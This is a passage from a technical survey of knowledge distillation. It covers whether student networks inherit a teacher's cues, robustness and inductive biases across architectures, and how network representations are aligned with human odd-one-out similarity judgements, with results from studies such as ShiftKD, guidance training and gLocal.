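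Hints worked best on coloured digits, although they had failed to transfer colour invariance on ImageNet. This is probably because the digit network was tiny. Only two trainable layers followed the matched layer, so the student had less opportunity to diverge from the teacher after it.

Grey digits can't fully determine how a student responds to colour. A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so if a filter in the first layer has a separate weight for each colour, grey images constrain only the sum of the three weights. Two students could match the teacher on every grey digit and still respond differently to a red background. Part of the student's success must therefore depend on its starting weights and how it trained.

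The same approach worked on photographs. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on four image collections and its students on three of them. On the fourth, accuracy rose from 54.3% for the independent student to 71.8% with output matching, 68.0% with hints and 61.7% with the contrastive loss. In a second test, the students trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings but not photographs. Their accuracy on photographs was 40.9% for the independent student, 49.9% with output matching, 48.3% with hints and 44.5% with the contrastive loss. These results show that a student can benefit from its teacher's broader training data, but accuracy doesn't measure how often the two gave the same answers.

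### Matching outputs by using a different cue

When every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, as in the earlier example, a student can match its teacher using the background alone. Suppose the teacher gives the correct animal a probability of 0.9, and 1% of the photographs break the pattern. On those photographs, a student that uses only the background gives the wrong animal a probability of 0.9, and its KL divergence from the teacher is 1.76. The average over all the photographs is only about 0.018, so a student that uses the animal instead has only a slightly lower loss. Networks also tend to learn the simpler of two useful cues, which is called simplicity bias, and the background may be the simpler one.

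More varied teacher outputs would help. If the teacher gives 0.95 to a cow in full view and 0.7 to a cow half hidden by a fence, a student can't reproduce the difference from the grass alone.

To find out which cue a network uses, one can change the cues separately. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a 2023 workshop paper, turn this into a definition. Let $z$ list the properties behind an image, such as its animal and background, and let $g(z)$ be the image that has those properties. A network $f$ uses a set of properties $I$ on that image if

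$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I=z_I .$$

A set of properties $I$ is called a mechanism if changing all the properties outside it leaves the network's output unchanged. The full set of properties always meets this condition, so the smallest such set is the informative one. For a network that ignores backgrounds, the smallest set contains only the animal. Wu and colleagues count knowledge as transferred when the student and teacher produce the same outputs under the same counterfactual changes, such as moving a cow from grass to sand.

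### Three losses and three cues

Wu and colleagues applied this idea to images that could contain a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set, and a box of random pixels over part of the photograph. The clothing had the same class number as the photograph, and the class also determined the box's position, so a network could identify the class from any of the three.

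The three cues can be combined into seven data sets, each with at least one cue. Wu and colleagues paired every choice of teacher data set with every choice of distillation data set and tested all 49 pairings on all seven data sets. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, and the students received no labels. The researchers ran each pairing with three random seeds for each of three losses.

The first loss was ordinary output matching. The second added a penalty for differences between the two networks' Jacobians, which list how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The third was Tian and colleagues' contrastive loss, the only one of the three that compares internal representations.

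Matching Jacobians is roughly the same as matching outputs on slightly altered copies of each image. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, then for small noise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\lVert s(x+\varepsilon)-t(x+\varepsilon)\rVert^2\;\approx\;\lVert s(x)-t(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert J_s(x)-J_t(x)\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the student's and teacher's outputs and $J_s$ and $J_t$ are their Jacobians. Suppose the student's output equals the background feature $a$ and the teacher's equals the animal feature $b$. On photographs where $a=b$, the outputs match perfectly. But the Jacobians are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their squared difference is 2, so the penalty exposes the wrong cue even without any exceptions in the data. With real images the constraint is weaker, because replacing grass with sand is not a small change to the pixels.

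With output matching, the student showed a strong simplicity bias. When the box was present in both the teacher's and the student's training images, the student learned the box almost perfectly and made little use of the photograph. The teacher had the same bias, so in this case the student inherited the teacher's mechanism.

Students could also learn a cue that their teacher had never seen. If a teacher classified by the box and the distillation images contained both the box and clothing, the teacher's answers effectively labelled the clothing too. The student could then classify by clothing alone, which the teacher could not do, so it had learned a different function even though it matched the teacher's outputs.

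Jacobian matching made students slightly more likely to learn cues that only the teacher had trained on, and slightly less likely to learn cues found only in the distillation data. It lowered the KL divergence between teacher and student when both had trained on the same cues, but raised it when their cues differed.

The contrastive loss gave the lowest KL divergence from the teacher and strongly reduced learning of the box when only one network's data contained it, but it also lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues think longer training might prevent this drop, though they didn't test this. Until someone does, the apparent resistance to shortcuts is hard to interpret, because a student that has learned less of everything will also have learned less of the shortcut.

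The low KL divergence is ambiguous too, because a cautious student can have a lower divergence than a confident one without matching the teacher's top answer more often. With ten classes, a student that gives them all equal probability has a KL divergence from its teacher of at most about 2.3, while a student that is confident in a different answer can have a much higher one.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern with strings of bits. The hard rule was to use some bits to select part of the string and then decide whether that part contained an odd number of ones. A few other bits could give a simpler cue to the same answer. The teacher had learned only the hard rule. Students also learned it whenever some of the distillation examples lacked the simple cue, but they took longer when such examples were rarer. When every example contained the cue, students never learned the hard rule. Jacobian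 matching sped up learning, but students still needed some examples without the cue. Wu and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of data.

### Higher accuracy is not closer agreement

Most studies of distillation under distribution shift measure only accuracy, which can be a misleading guide to whether the student behaves like the teacher, even on familiar data. On CIFAR-10, *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy gains were concentrated among ResNet-34 students, although teacher-student agreement was about the same for all pairs.

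*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of distillation methods under distribution shift. The researchers distilled ResNet-50 teachers into ResNet-18 students on five data sets. The test images either differ in style from the training images or lack a link, present in training, between the label and a misleading cue. Most of the methods train the student on the labels and the teacher's outputs, and add a further loss. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods.

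| Training | Average of five data sets | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 53.8% | 63.5% |
| Output matching | 56.3% | 65.4% |
| With attention maps | 55.8% | 65.5% |
| With contrastive loss | 55.3% | 63.9% |
| With similarity-preserving loss | 55.2% | 65.2% |
| With hints | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| With distances and angles | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Teacher | 57.8% | 70.7% |

OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles. No added loss, including those not shown here, improved on the average for output matching, and the best equaled it. The worst results may be partly due to the weights on the added losses, because Zhang and colleagues usually took the weights from the original papers, which used other data.

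ColorMNIST, one of the five data sets, shows why accuracy and agreement have to be measured separately. Colour predicts which of two classes a digit belongs to, but the relationship is reversed at test time. The teacher got only 11.9% right, the output-matched student 12.9% and the student without a teacher 11.0%. Because there are only two classes, two networks that are both wrong about an image give the same answer, so the output-matched student must agree with the teacher on at least 75% of the test images and the student without a teacher on at least 77%. Both students behave much like the teacher, but they could have learned to rely on colour from the data alone.

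### Distilling vision-language models

Large vision-language models are attractive teachers because they often perform well on unfamiliar images. *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* (2023) proposed passing on the structure of such a teacher's feature space so that small students would generalize better. CLIP, the best-known of these models, has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's final representation, or embedding, with the embeddings of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog".

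The text embeddings therefore act as the readout, so a student that matches the teacher's image and text embeddings acquires both the representation and a compatible readout.

*Recursive CLIP* (Mazurek, Presta and Byra, 2026) tested several losses one at a time, adding each to CLIP's usual training on images and captions. The student and teacher had the same design. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. It covers fewer classes than ImageNet, so the two columns can't be compared.

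| Added loss | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Final image and text embeddings | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Similarities between images and captions | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| Intermediate image activations | 31.0% | 47.5% |

The loss on similarities is the nearest equivalent to output matching, because CLIP computes its output from those similarities. Matching embeddings did far better, the opposite of the pattern in ShiftKD. This may be because the similarity loss compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, while an exact match of embeddings would determine the image's similarity to any text. But the losses also had very different weights (2,000 for embeddings and 1 for similarities), and each result comes from a single run.

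In *CLIP-RD*, Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) distilled a larger CLIP model into a smaller one, adding more relational losses to an existing mixture of embedding, contrastive and similarity losses. The additions raised the student's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.2% on ImageNet, from 69.8% to 71.8% on ImageNet-R and from 43.5% to 44.8% on sketches. The gains were about as large on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, and the student remained 13 to 16 points below its teacher.

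Chung and colleagues justify their losses by noting that the older similarity loss doesn't change when all of a student's image and text embeddings rotate together. This invariance alone can't explain the improvement, because the student's readout rotates too, so its answers stay the same.

Chung and colleagues also distilled from a weaker teacher that was 46.8% accurate on ImageNet-R. One of its students beat it, reaching 51.3%, compared with 43.8% when trained without a teacher. Neither of these CLIP studies reports how often student and teacher agreed.

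### When the teacher resists a misleading cue

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, measured agreement between students and teachers. The teachers were trained using methods meant to stop them from relying on misleading cues in text or images, and the students learned by matching the teachers' outputs. The students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often diverged on unfamiliar data. Average agreement was similar with and without distillation, although agreement on unfamiliar data varied widely between methods and models.

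Cheng and colleagues also compared internal representations with CKA. On familiar data, the student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers. On unfamiliar data, the match weakened in the middle and late layers. This could not be seen from a high CKA score on familiar data, much as with Han's restored language models. The students were not trained with a representation loss, so the study doesn't show whether such a loss would have kept the layers aligned.

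### What makes transfer more likely

The strongest evidence on distillation data comes from biased data. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, distilled a teacher language model that was 78.8% accurate on its worst group, the combination of label and misleading cue where it was least accurate. A student trained to match the teacher's outputs on biased text was only 46.2% accurate on its own worst group. A student of the same size trained with debiasing and no teacher did better.

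Lee and Lee then gave the student the teacher's last layer and matched the features below it, as SimKD does. This was still not enough on biased data, so they also gave more weight to examples that an ordinary, biased network misclassified. On pictures of birds against land or water, this raised worst-group accuracy by more than 16 points. Feature matching needs no labels, so they could also match features on unrelated ImageNet photographs, and doing so worked better than several other distillation methods.

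Cheng and colleagues found that less biased training data reduced the student's accuracy deficit on unfamiliar data from 7.3 points to 5.4. They trained both the teacher and the student on this data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the distillation data. Distilling in several steps through models of intermediate size reduced the deficit to 5.9 points, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5.

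Adding variety at random is less effective. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the best automatic image distortions raised average accuracy from 56.3% to 57.3%, while random pixel noise lowered it to 45.0%. To help, the added images have to break the links that let a student use the wrong cue, and many distortions leave those links intact.

The teacher's outputs also have to carry information that the labels don't. Ojha and colleagues tested this by replacing the teacher's outputs with soft labels made from the correct answer and random noise. The student's colour invariance rose only marginally, far less than it did with a colour-invariant teacher.

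A better teacher helps little if the distillation data let the student ignore what makes the teacher better. Zhang and colleagues trained a ColorMNIST teacher with a method designed to reduce its reliance on colour, which raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 26.6%. Its student reached 11.4%, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary teacher's student. The training images still linked colour to the label, so the student could match most of the teacher's answers by colour.

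Matching later layers is usually safer. In a test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Zhang and colleagues added a feature loss at one of four depths. Output matching alone averaged 81.1% accuracy. Adding the loss at the last depth raised the average to 82.1%, mainly because accuracy on sketches rose from 69.4% to 74.2%. Adding it at any of the three earlier depths lowered the average to between 71.7% and 75.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early features carry stylistic details that mislead the student when the style changes.

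Matching earlier layers worked better in the digit experiment and in the CLIP experiment of Mazurek and colleagues, where matching activations throughout the image encoder gave the best result on ImageNet-R. In both experiments, the teacher and student had the same architecture. When Mazurek and colleagues instead used a student that applied a single block twelve times, the same loss gave 17.0% on ImageNet-R, the lowest score of any loss they tried on that student.

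## Can representation matching pass on the inductive bias of a different architecture?

Saying that a student has inherited its teacher's inductive bias is a stronger claim than saying that it copies the teacher's answers. Many functions fit the same training data, and a network's architecture makes some of them easier to reach in training. A student that copies its teacher's answers has acquired one of the teacher's solutions, but if it had also acquired the bias, it would tend to find the same kind of solution when trained on new data without a teacher.

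A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Shifting a digit three pixels to the right shifts the resulting activations too, and pooling layers then discard much of the information about position. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so learning to detect a stroke on the left does little to help it detect the same stroke on the right. Both networks can classify centred digits almost perfectly, but only the convolutional network is likely to recognize shifted ones.

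### Copying the effects of a bias

*Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) reported the first systematic test of whether such preferences survive distillation. The first task was choosing the right verb form in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearby singular noun can lead a network to choose "is". The teacher was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. The students were transformers, which can access all the words at once, and they trained only on the LSTM's output probabilities.

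Abnar and colleagues also modified the transformer to give it parts of the LSTM's inductive bias. One version could not attend to later words, and another also reused the same layer at every depth. The table gives accuracy on about a million test sentences.

| Student | No teacher | Teacher with the student's architecture | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| No looking ahead | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
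| No looking ahead, one reused layer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% |

An LSTM trained without a teacher scored 97.7%. The LSTM teacher raised the scores of all three students by 0.6 to 0.8 points. This closed about a quarter of the gap to the LSTM for the ordinary transformer and well over half for the other two, which started closer. The LSTM teacher also made the transformers' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Transformer teachers did not have this effect, so soft targets alone probably don't explain it.

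A second version of the experiment gives better evidence of a changed preference. Abnar and colleagues trained the networks to predict every next word, then averaged verb accuracy over groups of sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns. A transformer scored 91.9% without a teacher and 93.2% with a small LSTM as its teacher. The LSTM improved the transformer on this part of the task, which suits recurrent networks, even though it made the transformer worse at predicting words in general, raising its perplexity from 57.5 to 59.1.

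For the second task, the researchers trained convolutional and fully connected networks on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested them on digits that had been resized or shifted. The distilled students again trained on outputs alone.

| Student | Ordinary digits | Resized | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no teacher | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected, fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
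| Fully connected, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional, no teacher | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional, fully connected teacher | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

The convolutional teacher closed about two thirds of the gap on resized digits but less than a quarter of it on shifted ones. This may be partly because the training digits sit in the middle of a mostly black image. A first-layer weight attached to a pixel that is always black during training gets no gradient, whatever the teacher's outputs are. When a shifted digit reaches that pixel, the student uses an untrained weight.

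The student in the last row of the table learned to copy a type of network that gets most shifted digits wrong, yet it classified 97.6% of them correctly. On these unfamiliar images, the student's own architecture mattered far more than its teacher's.

Abnar and colleagues also compared how the networks arranged inputs in their penultimate layers and drew the results as two-dimensional maps. Fully connected students of convolutional teachers moved towards the convolutional networks, but convolutional students of fully connected teachers did not move towards the fully connected ones. Students changed little when their teachers had the same architecture. Two-dimensional maps can distort distances, so they are better evidence of the direction of these changes than of their size. The training loss never compared internal activations, so the experiment can't show what a representation loss would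 do.

A mathematical model supports the idea that a teacher's outputs can pass on an inductive bias. In *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020) analysed a linear student that could use only some of its weights. Its teacher had been trained with a penalty on large weights, which is one kind of inductive bias. By matching the teacher's outputs, the student gained the benefit of that penalty without anyone having to know what the penalty was. But applying the penalty directly to the student and tuning it worked about as well as distillation.

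In all these experiments, the student acquired the effects of a bias on one task. Its architecture was unchanged, and it was not retrained on a new task to see whether the preference remained.

### Guiding a network layer by layer

Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, matched representations instead of outputs. They call the student the target and the teacher the guide, and their method guidance. The target learns its task from labels while a second loss pulls its layers towards the guide's:

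$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\sum_i\big(1-\text{CKA}(X_i,Y_i)\big),$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the guide's and target's activations at the $i$-th pair of layers. The guide's weights never change. The researchers spread the guide's layers evenly over the target's, so each layer of an 18-layer guide supervises every second or third layer of a 50-layer target. They computed CKA on batches of 256 inputs.

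The labels train the target's readout, which avoids the problem that Han found when a language model learned from CKA alone.

Subramaniam and colleagues chose targets that were badly suited to their tasks. On ImageNet, these were two fully connected networks and a ResNet-50 without its skip connections, which normally let a layer's input bypass the layer. On sequences, a recurrent network copied lists of numbers or predicted text, and a transformer judged whether a string contained an even number of ones. For each pair of target and guide, they tried the guide both trained and with random weights. ImageNet scores count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses.

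| Target and task | Guide | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-50 without skip connections, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent, copying | Transformer | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, even number of ones | Recurrent | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
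| Recurrent, text (perplexity, lower is better) | Transformer | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

Every trained guide improved its target, and four of the six untrained guides did too. Some of the improved networks still perform poorly. The guided 50-layer network is far less accurate than the unguided three-layer one, and ResNet-18 itself scores 89.2%. The researchers judged success by whether the original failure disappeared, and the 50-layer network stopped overfitting.

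The most surprising results come from the untrained guides. An untrained ResNet-18 puts the right class in its top five 0.24% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it has no useful answers to pass on. Any benefit must come from how its random layers represent the images. The untrained guide did not help the ResNet without skip connections, perhaps because its architecture was already so close to the guide's that random weights added nothing. The researchers suspect that, to judge strings, the transformer needed features that only a trained guide has.

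In two cases an untrained guide worked better than a trained one. This may be partly because random representations are easier to match, as the targets usually reduced the CKA loss faster with untrained guides. The advantage also depends on the similarity measure. Most of it disappeared when Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the 50-layer experiment with representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two networks' tables of distances between inputs. The trained guide then gave 11.0% and the untrained guide 11.7%.

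To see whether the targets had become more like their particular guides, the researchers guided one fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. They then measured how much each pair of networks agreed, beyond chance, in which images they got right and wrong. The two guided networks were about as consistent with each other as the two guides were. This suggests that the targets did become more like their guides, but doesn't prove it, because two pairs of networks can have the same consistency score while making quite different mistakes.

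### What can an untrained guide pass on?

An untrained guide might transfer something specific to its architecture, such as a convolutional network's treatment of position. Or it might just put the target in a state that makes training work better, which many other guides could do equally well. Accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary validation images doesn't show which is happening, but tests on shifted images, like those of Abnar and colleagues, would help.

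Two more experiments favour the second explanation, at least for the 50-layer network. In one, Subramaniam and colleagues removed the guide after 150 training steps, about 3% of one pass through ImageNet, and the network still did not overfit. The later conference version of *Training the Untrainable* concludes that a better starting point alone can reduce the overfitting.

In the other experiment, the target received photographs while the untrained guide received random noise. The target still did much better than without a guide, though worse than when both networks received the same photographs. The researchers interpret this as a prior being transferred without any knowledge of the images. But each photograph was paired with an unrelated noise pattern, so the target could not have learned from the loss which photographs a convolutional network represents as similar.

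The CKA formula suggests what the target could have learned instead. Suppose the guide keeps all $b$ noise patterns about equally far apart. If $L$ is the target's centred Gram matrix, the score then reduces to

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\text{tr}(L)}{\sqrt{b-1}\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

With 256 inputs, this is 0.06 if the target's activations all lie along one line and 0.63 if they spread evenly over 100 directions. So the loss would reward the target for keeping its inputs distinct, which is useful in a very deep network but isn't specific to convolution. A more specific control would give an untrained ResNet the same photographs, with the same pixel shuffle applied to each. This would keep the guide's depth and skip connections but destroy the spatial patterns that convolution relies on. If the target still gained as much, the gain would not be due to how convolution handles space.

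Outputs from an untrained network are a less reliable signal. According to MIT CSAIL's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential*, a news article on the guidance research, distillation from an untrained teacher's outputs failed completely in cases where guidance still helped. But *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) reports that a student trained to match a random teacher's outputs developed better features than its teacher. A linear classifier trained with labels was more accurate on the student's features than on either the teacher's features or the raw images. These results are compatible because a student can learn useful features from meaningless targets and still need labels to turn those features into correct predictions. The second result also shows that a student can gain from a teacher that has learned nothing.

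### Transferring depth before training begins

If a guide mainly provides a better starting point, it should still help when used only at the start. Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026) tested this in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*. They aligned the upper half of a target's layers with those of an untrained guide, discarded the guide, and then trained the target on labels for 100 passes through the data, while targets without a guide trained for 101 passes.

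Their argument for why this should work connects the Gram matrix to inductive bias. Suppose the readout starts with all its weights at zero. The first training step then changes only the readout, because the gradient for the earlier layers is multiplied by the readout's weights. If $K$ is the uncentred Gram matrix of the last features, $G$ is the gradient of the loss for each logit and $\eta$ is the step size, the new logits are

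$$F_1=-\eta\,K G.$$

A label on one image therefore changes the prediction for another in proportion to the inner product of their representations, so even an untrained network can favour some solutions over others. In an untrained convolutional network with pooling, a digit and its shifted copy have similar representations, so a label on one strongly affects the prediction for the other. In a fully connected network, the effect is weaker when the two images share few bright pixels.

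A target whose Gram matrix is close to the guide's will also learn in nearly the same way at first:

$$\lVert F_1^S-F_1^D\rVert_F\;\leq\;\eta\,\lVert K_S-K_D\rVert_{\text{op}}\,\lVert G\rVert_F,$$

where $S$ is the target, $D$ is the guide and the middle term is the most that the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector. The bound covers only one step, and a high CKA doesn't guarantee that it is small, because the bound also depends on the scale and mean of the features. Still, aligned ResNets and vision transformers did stay closer to their guides than ordinary targets throughout training.

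The experiments covered ResNets, vision transformers, ConvNeXtV2 convolutional networks, and GPT-2 language models, with five random seeds each. Deeper guides improved shallow targets by up to about four percentage points on ImageNet, or four points of perplexity on text. A 10-layer ResNet gained more from a 152-layer guide than from a 50- or 101-layer one. Guides with the target's own architecture had little effect, and shallower guides usually left performance unchanged or slightly worse. A vision transformer with coarse image patches also improved after alignment with one that uses finer patches.

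These controls are strong evidence that the guide's architecture matters and that alignment alone isn't enough. The target also had no guide while it learned the task, so the result is closer to the transfer of a bias than any result from the distillation experiments. The target may still have inherited something rather general. Alignment on random noise also helped, and the guides and targets in the depth experiments came from the same family, so they differed much less than a convolutional network and a fully connected one.

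In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) replaced a ResNet-18's convolutional layers one at a time with fully connected ones, training the replacements to match the original activations by CKA. After replacing every layer, they trained the whole network on labels, and it reached 62.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.7% for the original ResNet. A network with the same replacement layers but no matching reached 40.0% after the same number of training steps.

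This result is much better than the guided 50-layer network's, but the methods differ in several ways, and even the 40.0% baseline shows that the new target was easier to train. Untrained guides worked about as well as trained ones across the conversions tested, so much of the benefit seems to come from the guide's architecture or from easier optimization, and relatively little from learned features.

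### Between transformers and convolutional networks

Distillation between a transformer and a convolutional network has had less success. Ojha and colleagues used output matching to distil Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, into a ResNet18, then compared the two networks by CKA at seven depths. The student became more accurate than a ResNet18 trained independently. But its representations were about as unlike the teacher's as the independent network's were at every depth except the last, where the loss applied. When the teacher was a ResNet50, the corresponding layers became more alike. A ResNet18 can apparently improve by learning from a transformer's outputs without processing images more like a transformer.

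A vision transformer that relied on shape rather than texture in 61.5% of its correct decisions also passed on hardly any of this preference to its ResNet18 students, which fits the weak transfer of other traits from transformers. The ResNet50 trained on stylized images passed on some of its shape preference, but that preference was stronger than the transformer's.

A suitable loss can make the layers more similar. *Cross-Architecture Distillation Made Simple with Redundancy Suppression* (2025) describes a loss that favours information both architectures can represent. It raised CKA at several stages when a convolutional teacher taught ResMLP, a network built from fully connected layers. When a vision transformer taught a small convolutional network, similarity rose in the middle and deep layers, but it rose in some places and fell in others in the shallow layers.

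Researchers disagree about whether to match internal features across architectures at all. *Distilling Knowledge from Heterogeneous Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that projecting both networks' features to the same width is not a general solution, because the features still contain information specific to each architecture. *Heterogeneous Asymmetric Contrastive Distillation* (2026) uses only the logits, which have the same meaning in any classifier with the same labels.

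The results may be mixed because student architectures differ in how much they constrain what the network learns. A fully connected network has few built-in assumptions about images, so a teacher or guide can strongly influence what it learns. A convolutional network has strong assumptions, and in the digit experiment it kept them even when its teacher lacked them. The ResNet18 students of transformers may have kept theirs too. They were also trained on labels, which further favored solutions that suit convolution. Testing this explanation would require distilling one transformer into both a fully connected and a convolutional student, with the same loss and data, and measuring how much of the transformer's shape preference each student acquires.

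## What happens when the target is human similarity judgements?

When the teacher is a person instead of a network, researchers have to infer the representation from that person's judgements about which things are alike.

### Odd-one-out choices

A common task shows a person three images and asks for the odd one out. Someone who picks the fern from a dog, a lizard and a fern has judged the dog and the lizard to be the most similar pair. THINGS, a data set behind much of this work, holds 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 photographs, each of a different object. The photographs form about 1.7 million pairs, so each pair came up about eight times on average. If people pick the third object as the odd one out whatever it is, the other two are very similar. Together, the choices define a rough table of similarities, much like a Gram matrix.

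A network can do the same task. Let $S_{ij}$ be the inner product of its features for images $i$ and $j$. The probability that the network keeps $i$ and $j$ together, which makes $k$ the odd one out, is

$$p(\{i,j\})=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose a network has two features, one for animals and one for green, leafy surroundings. A dog is at $(1,0)$, a lizard among leaves at $(1,2)$ and a fern at $(0,2)$. The inner products are 1 for dog and lizard, 4 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern. The network therefore pairs the lizard with the fern with a probability of 94%, while most people would pair it with the dog. Doubling the first feature and halving the second changes the inner products to 4, 1 and 0, so the network now usually pairs the lizard with the dog, as most people would.

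Researchers train a network on such data by minimizing $-\log p$ for the pair that each person kept together. Rotating all the features changes neither this loss nor CKA. Adding the same amount to all three similarities also leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between them.

### What a human teacher cannot supply

The most obvious difference from a teacher network is that there are no activations. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) describe human psychological representations as "not directly observable" in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. Similarity judgements can give a fairly detailed picture of these representations, but without activations, a hint loss has nothing to predict and a Gram matrix loss has no exact inner products to copy.

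People also can't supply a readout. Researchers can copy a network teacher's last layer into the student, but an odd-one-out choice doesn't show where a person draws the boundary between "lizard" and "frog". In the studies below that report classification accuracy, they trained a new linear classifier on ordinary labels, so any human influence on the answers had to come through the features.

Human judgements also can't cover a full training set. Those in THINGS cover about 0.4% of the possible triplets of its 1,854 photographs, and the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet form about $3.5\times10^{17}$ triplets. A network teacher could label as many of these as time allowed, but for human labels a person has to judge each one.

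The target is an average over many people rather than a single teacher, and that average may differ between cultures. People disagree about which of three images is the odd one out, so even an ideal model could match only about 67% of individual THINGS choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Keeping the detail that people weren't asked about

The simplest way to use the judgements is to keep a network's weights fixed and learn a linear map on top of its features. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, found that such a map can make the features much more human-like but much less useful.

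Their naive map replaces each feature vector $x$ with $Wx+b$ and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$ is the odd-one-out loss. The second term is a standard safeguard against overfitting, but here it does damage. THINGS has one photograph per object and its triplets are random, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories such as animals, food and tools. A feature that separates two breeds of dog hardly affects the first term, so the second term shrinks it towards zero.

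The alternative, called gLocal, keeps the map close to one that changes only the overall scale:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}+\lambda\lVert W-cI\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, so a feature that doesn't matter to the human judgements stays as it was. The local term penalizes changing which ImageNet images lie close to each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

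The table gives results for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The accuracy figures average six classification tasks with five labelled examples per class.

| Features | Agreement with THINGS choices | Five-example accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% |
| Naive map | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% |

The two maps agree with people equally often, but their accuracies differ by 22 points. They differ in how well they preserve local structure. In CLIP ViT-L, 76% of images kept the same nearest neighbour under gLocal, compared with only 12% under the naive map. CKA barely reflected this difference. The gLocal features scored as more similar to the naive ones than to the originals, because both maps had rearranged the high-variance directions that dominate the score.

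A linear map $W$ can help a linear classifier when there are few labels, even if $W$ is invertible and the classifier could have applied the same change itself. In the lizard example, suppose the only labelled examples are the dog, an animal, and the fern, a plant. In the original features, the lizard is at a distance of 2 from the dog and 1 from the fern, so a classifier that uses the nearest example labels it a plant. After the change of scale, the distances are 1 and 2, and the classifier labels it an animal. With hundreds of labelled animals and plants, a linear classifier would find the right feature in either version. The human judgements act as an inductive bias, which should matter less as labels accumulate.

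The gains were largest on tests that used broad categories. On Entity-13, which groups ImageNet classes into 13 categories, CLIP's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On textures it rose by 0.4 points, and two similar models trained on other data lost about a point. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels gained on Entity-13 and the related Entity-30 but hardly at all elsewhere. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that those networks lack the concepts people use to organize objects, in which case no linear map can recover them.

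Two controls test whether the human judgements matter. Dropping the human term and keeping only the local one gave no benefit. Replacing each human choice with a different image from the same triplet either left the features unchanged or made them substantially worse. So the gain doesn't come from the map alone or from fitting just any set of choices. But deliberately wrong choices make a weak control. A stronger one would use sensible similarities from another source, such as distances in a dictionary's hierarchy of nouns, to see how much of the two-point gain remained.

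### AligNet: a network that answers for people

A linear map can only rearrange the information already in a network's representations. To change the network itself, researchers need many more similarity judgements than people have given. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues generated artificial judgements with a method called AligNet.

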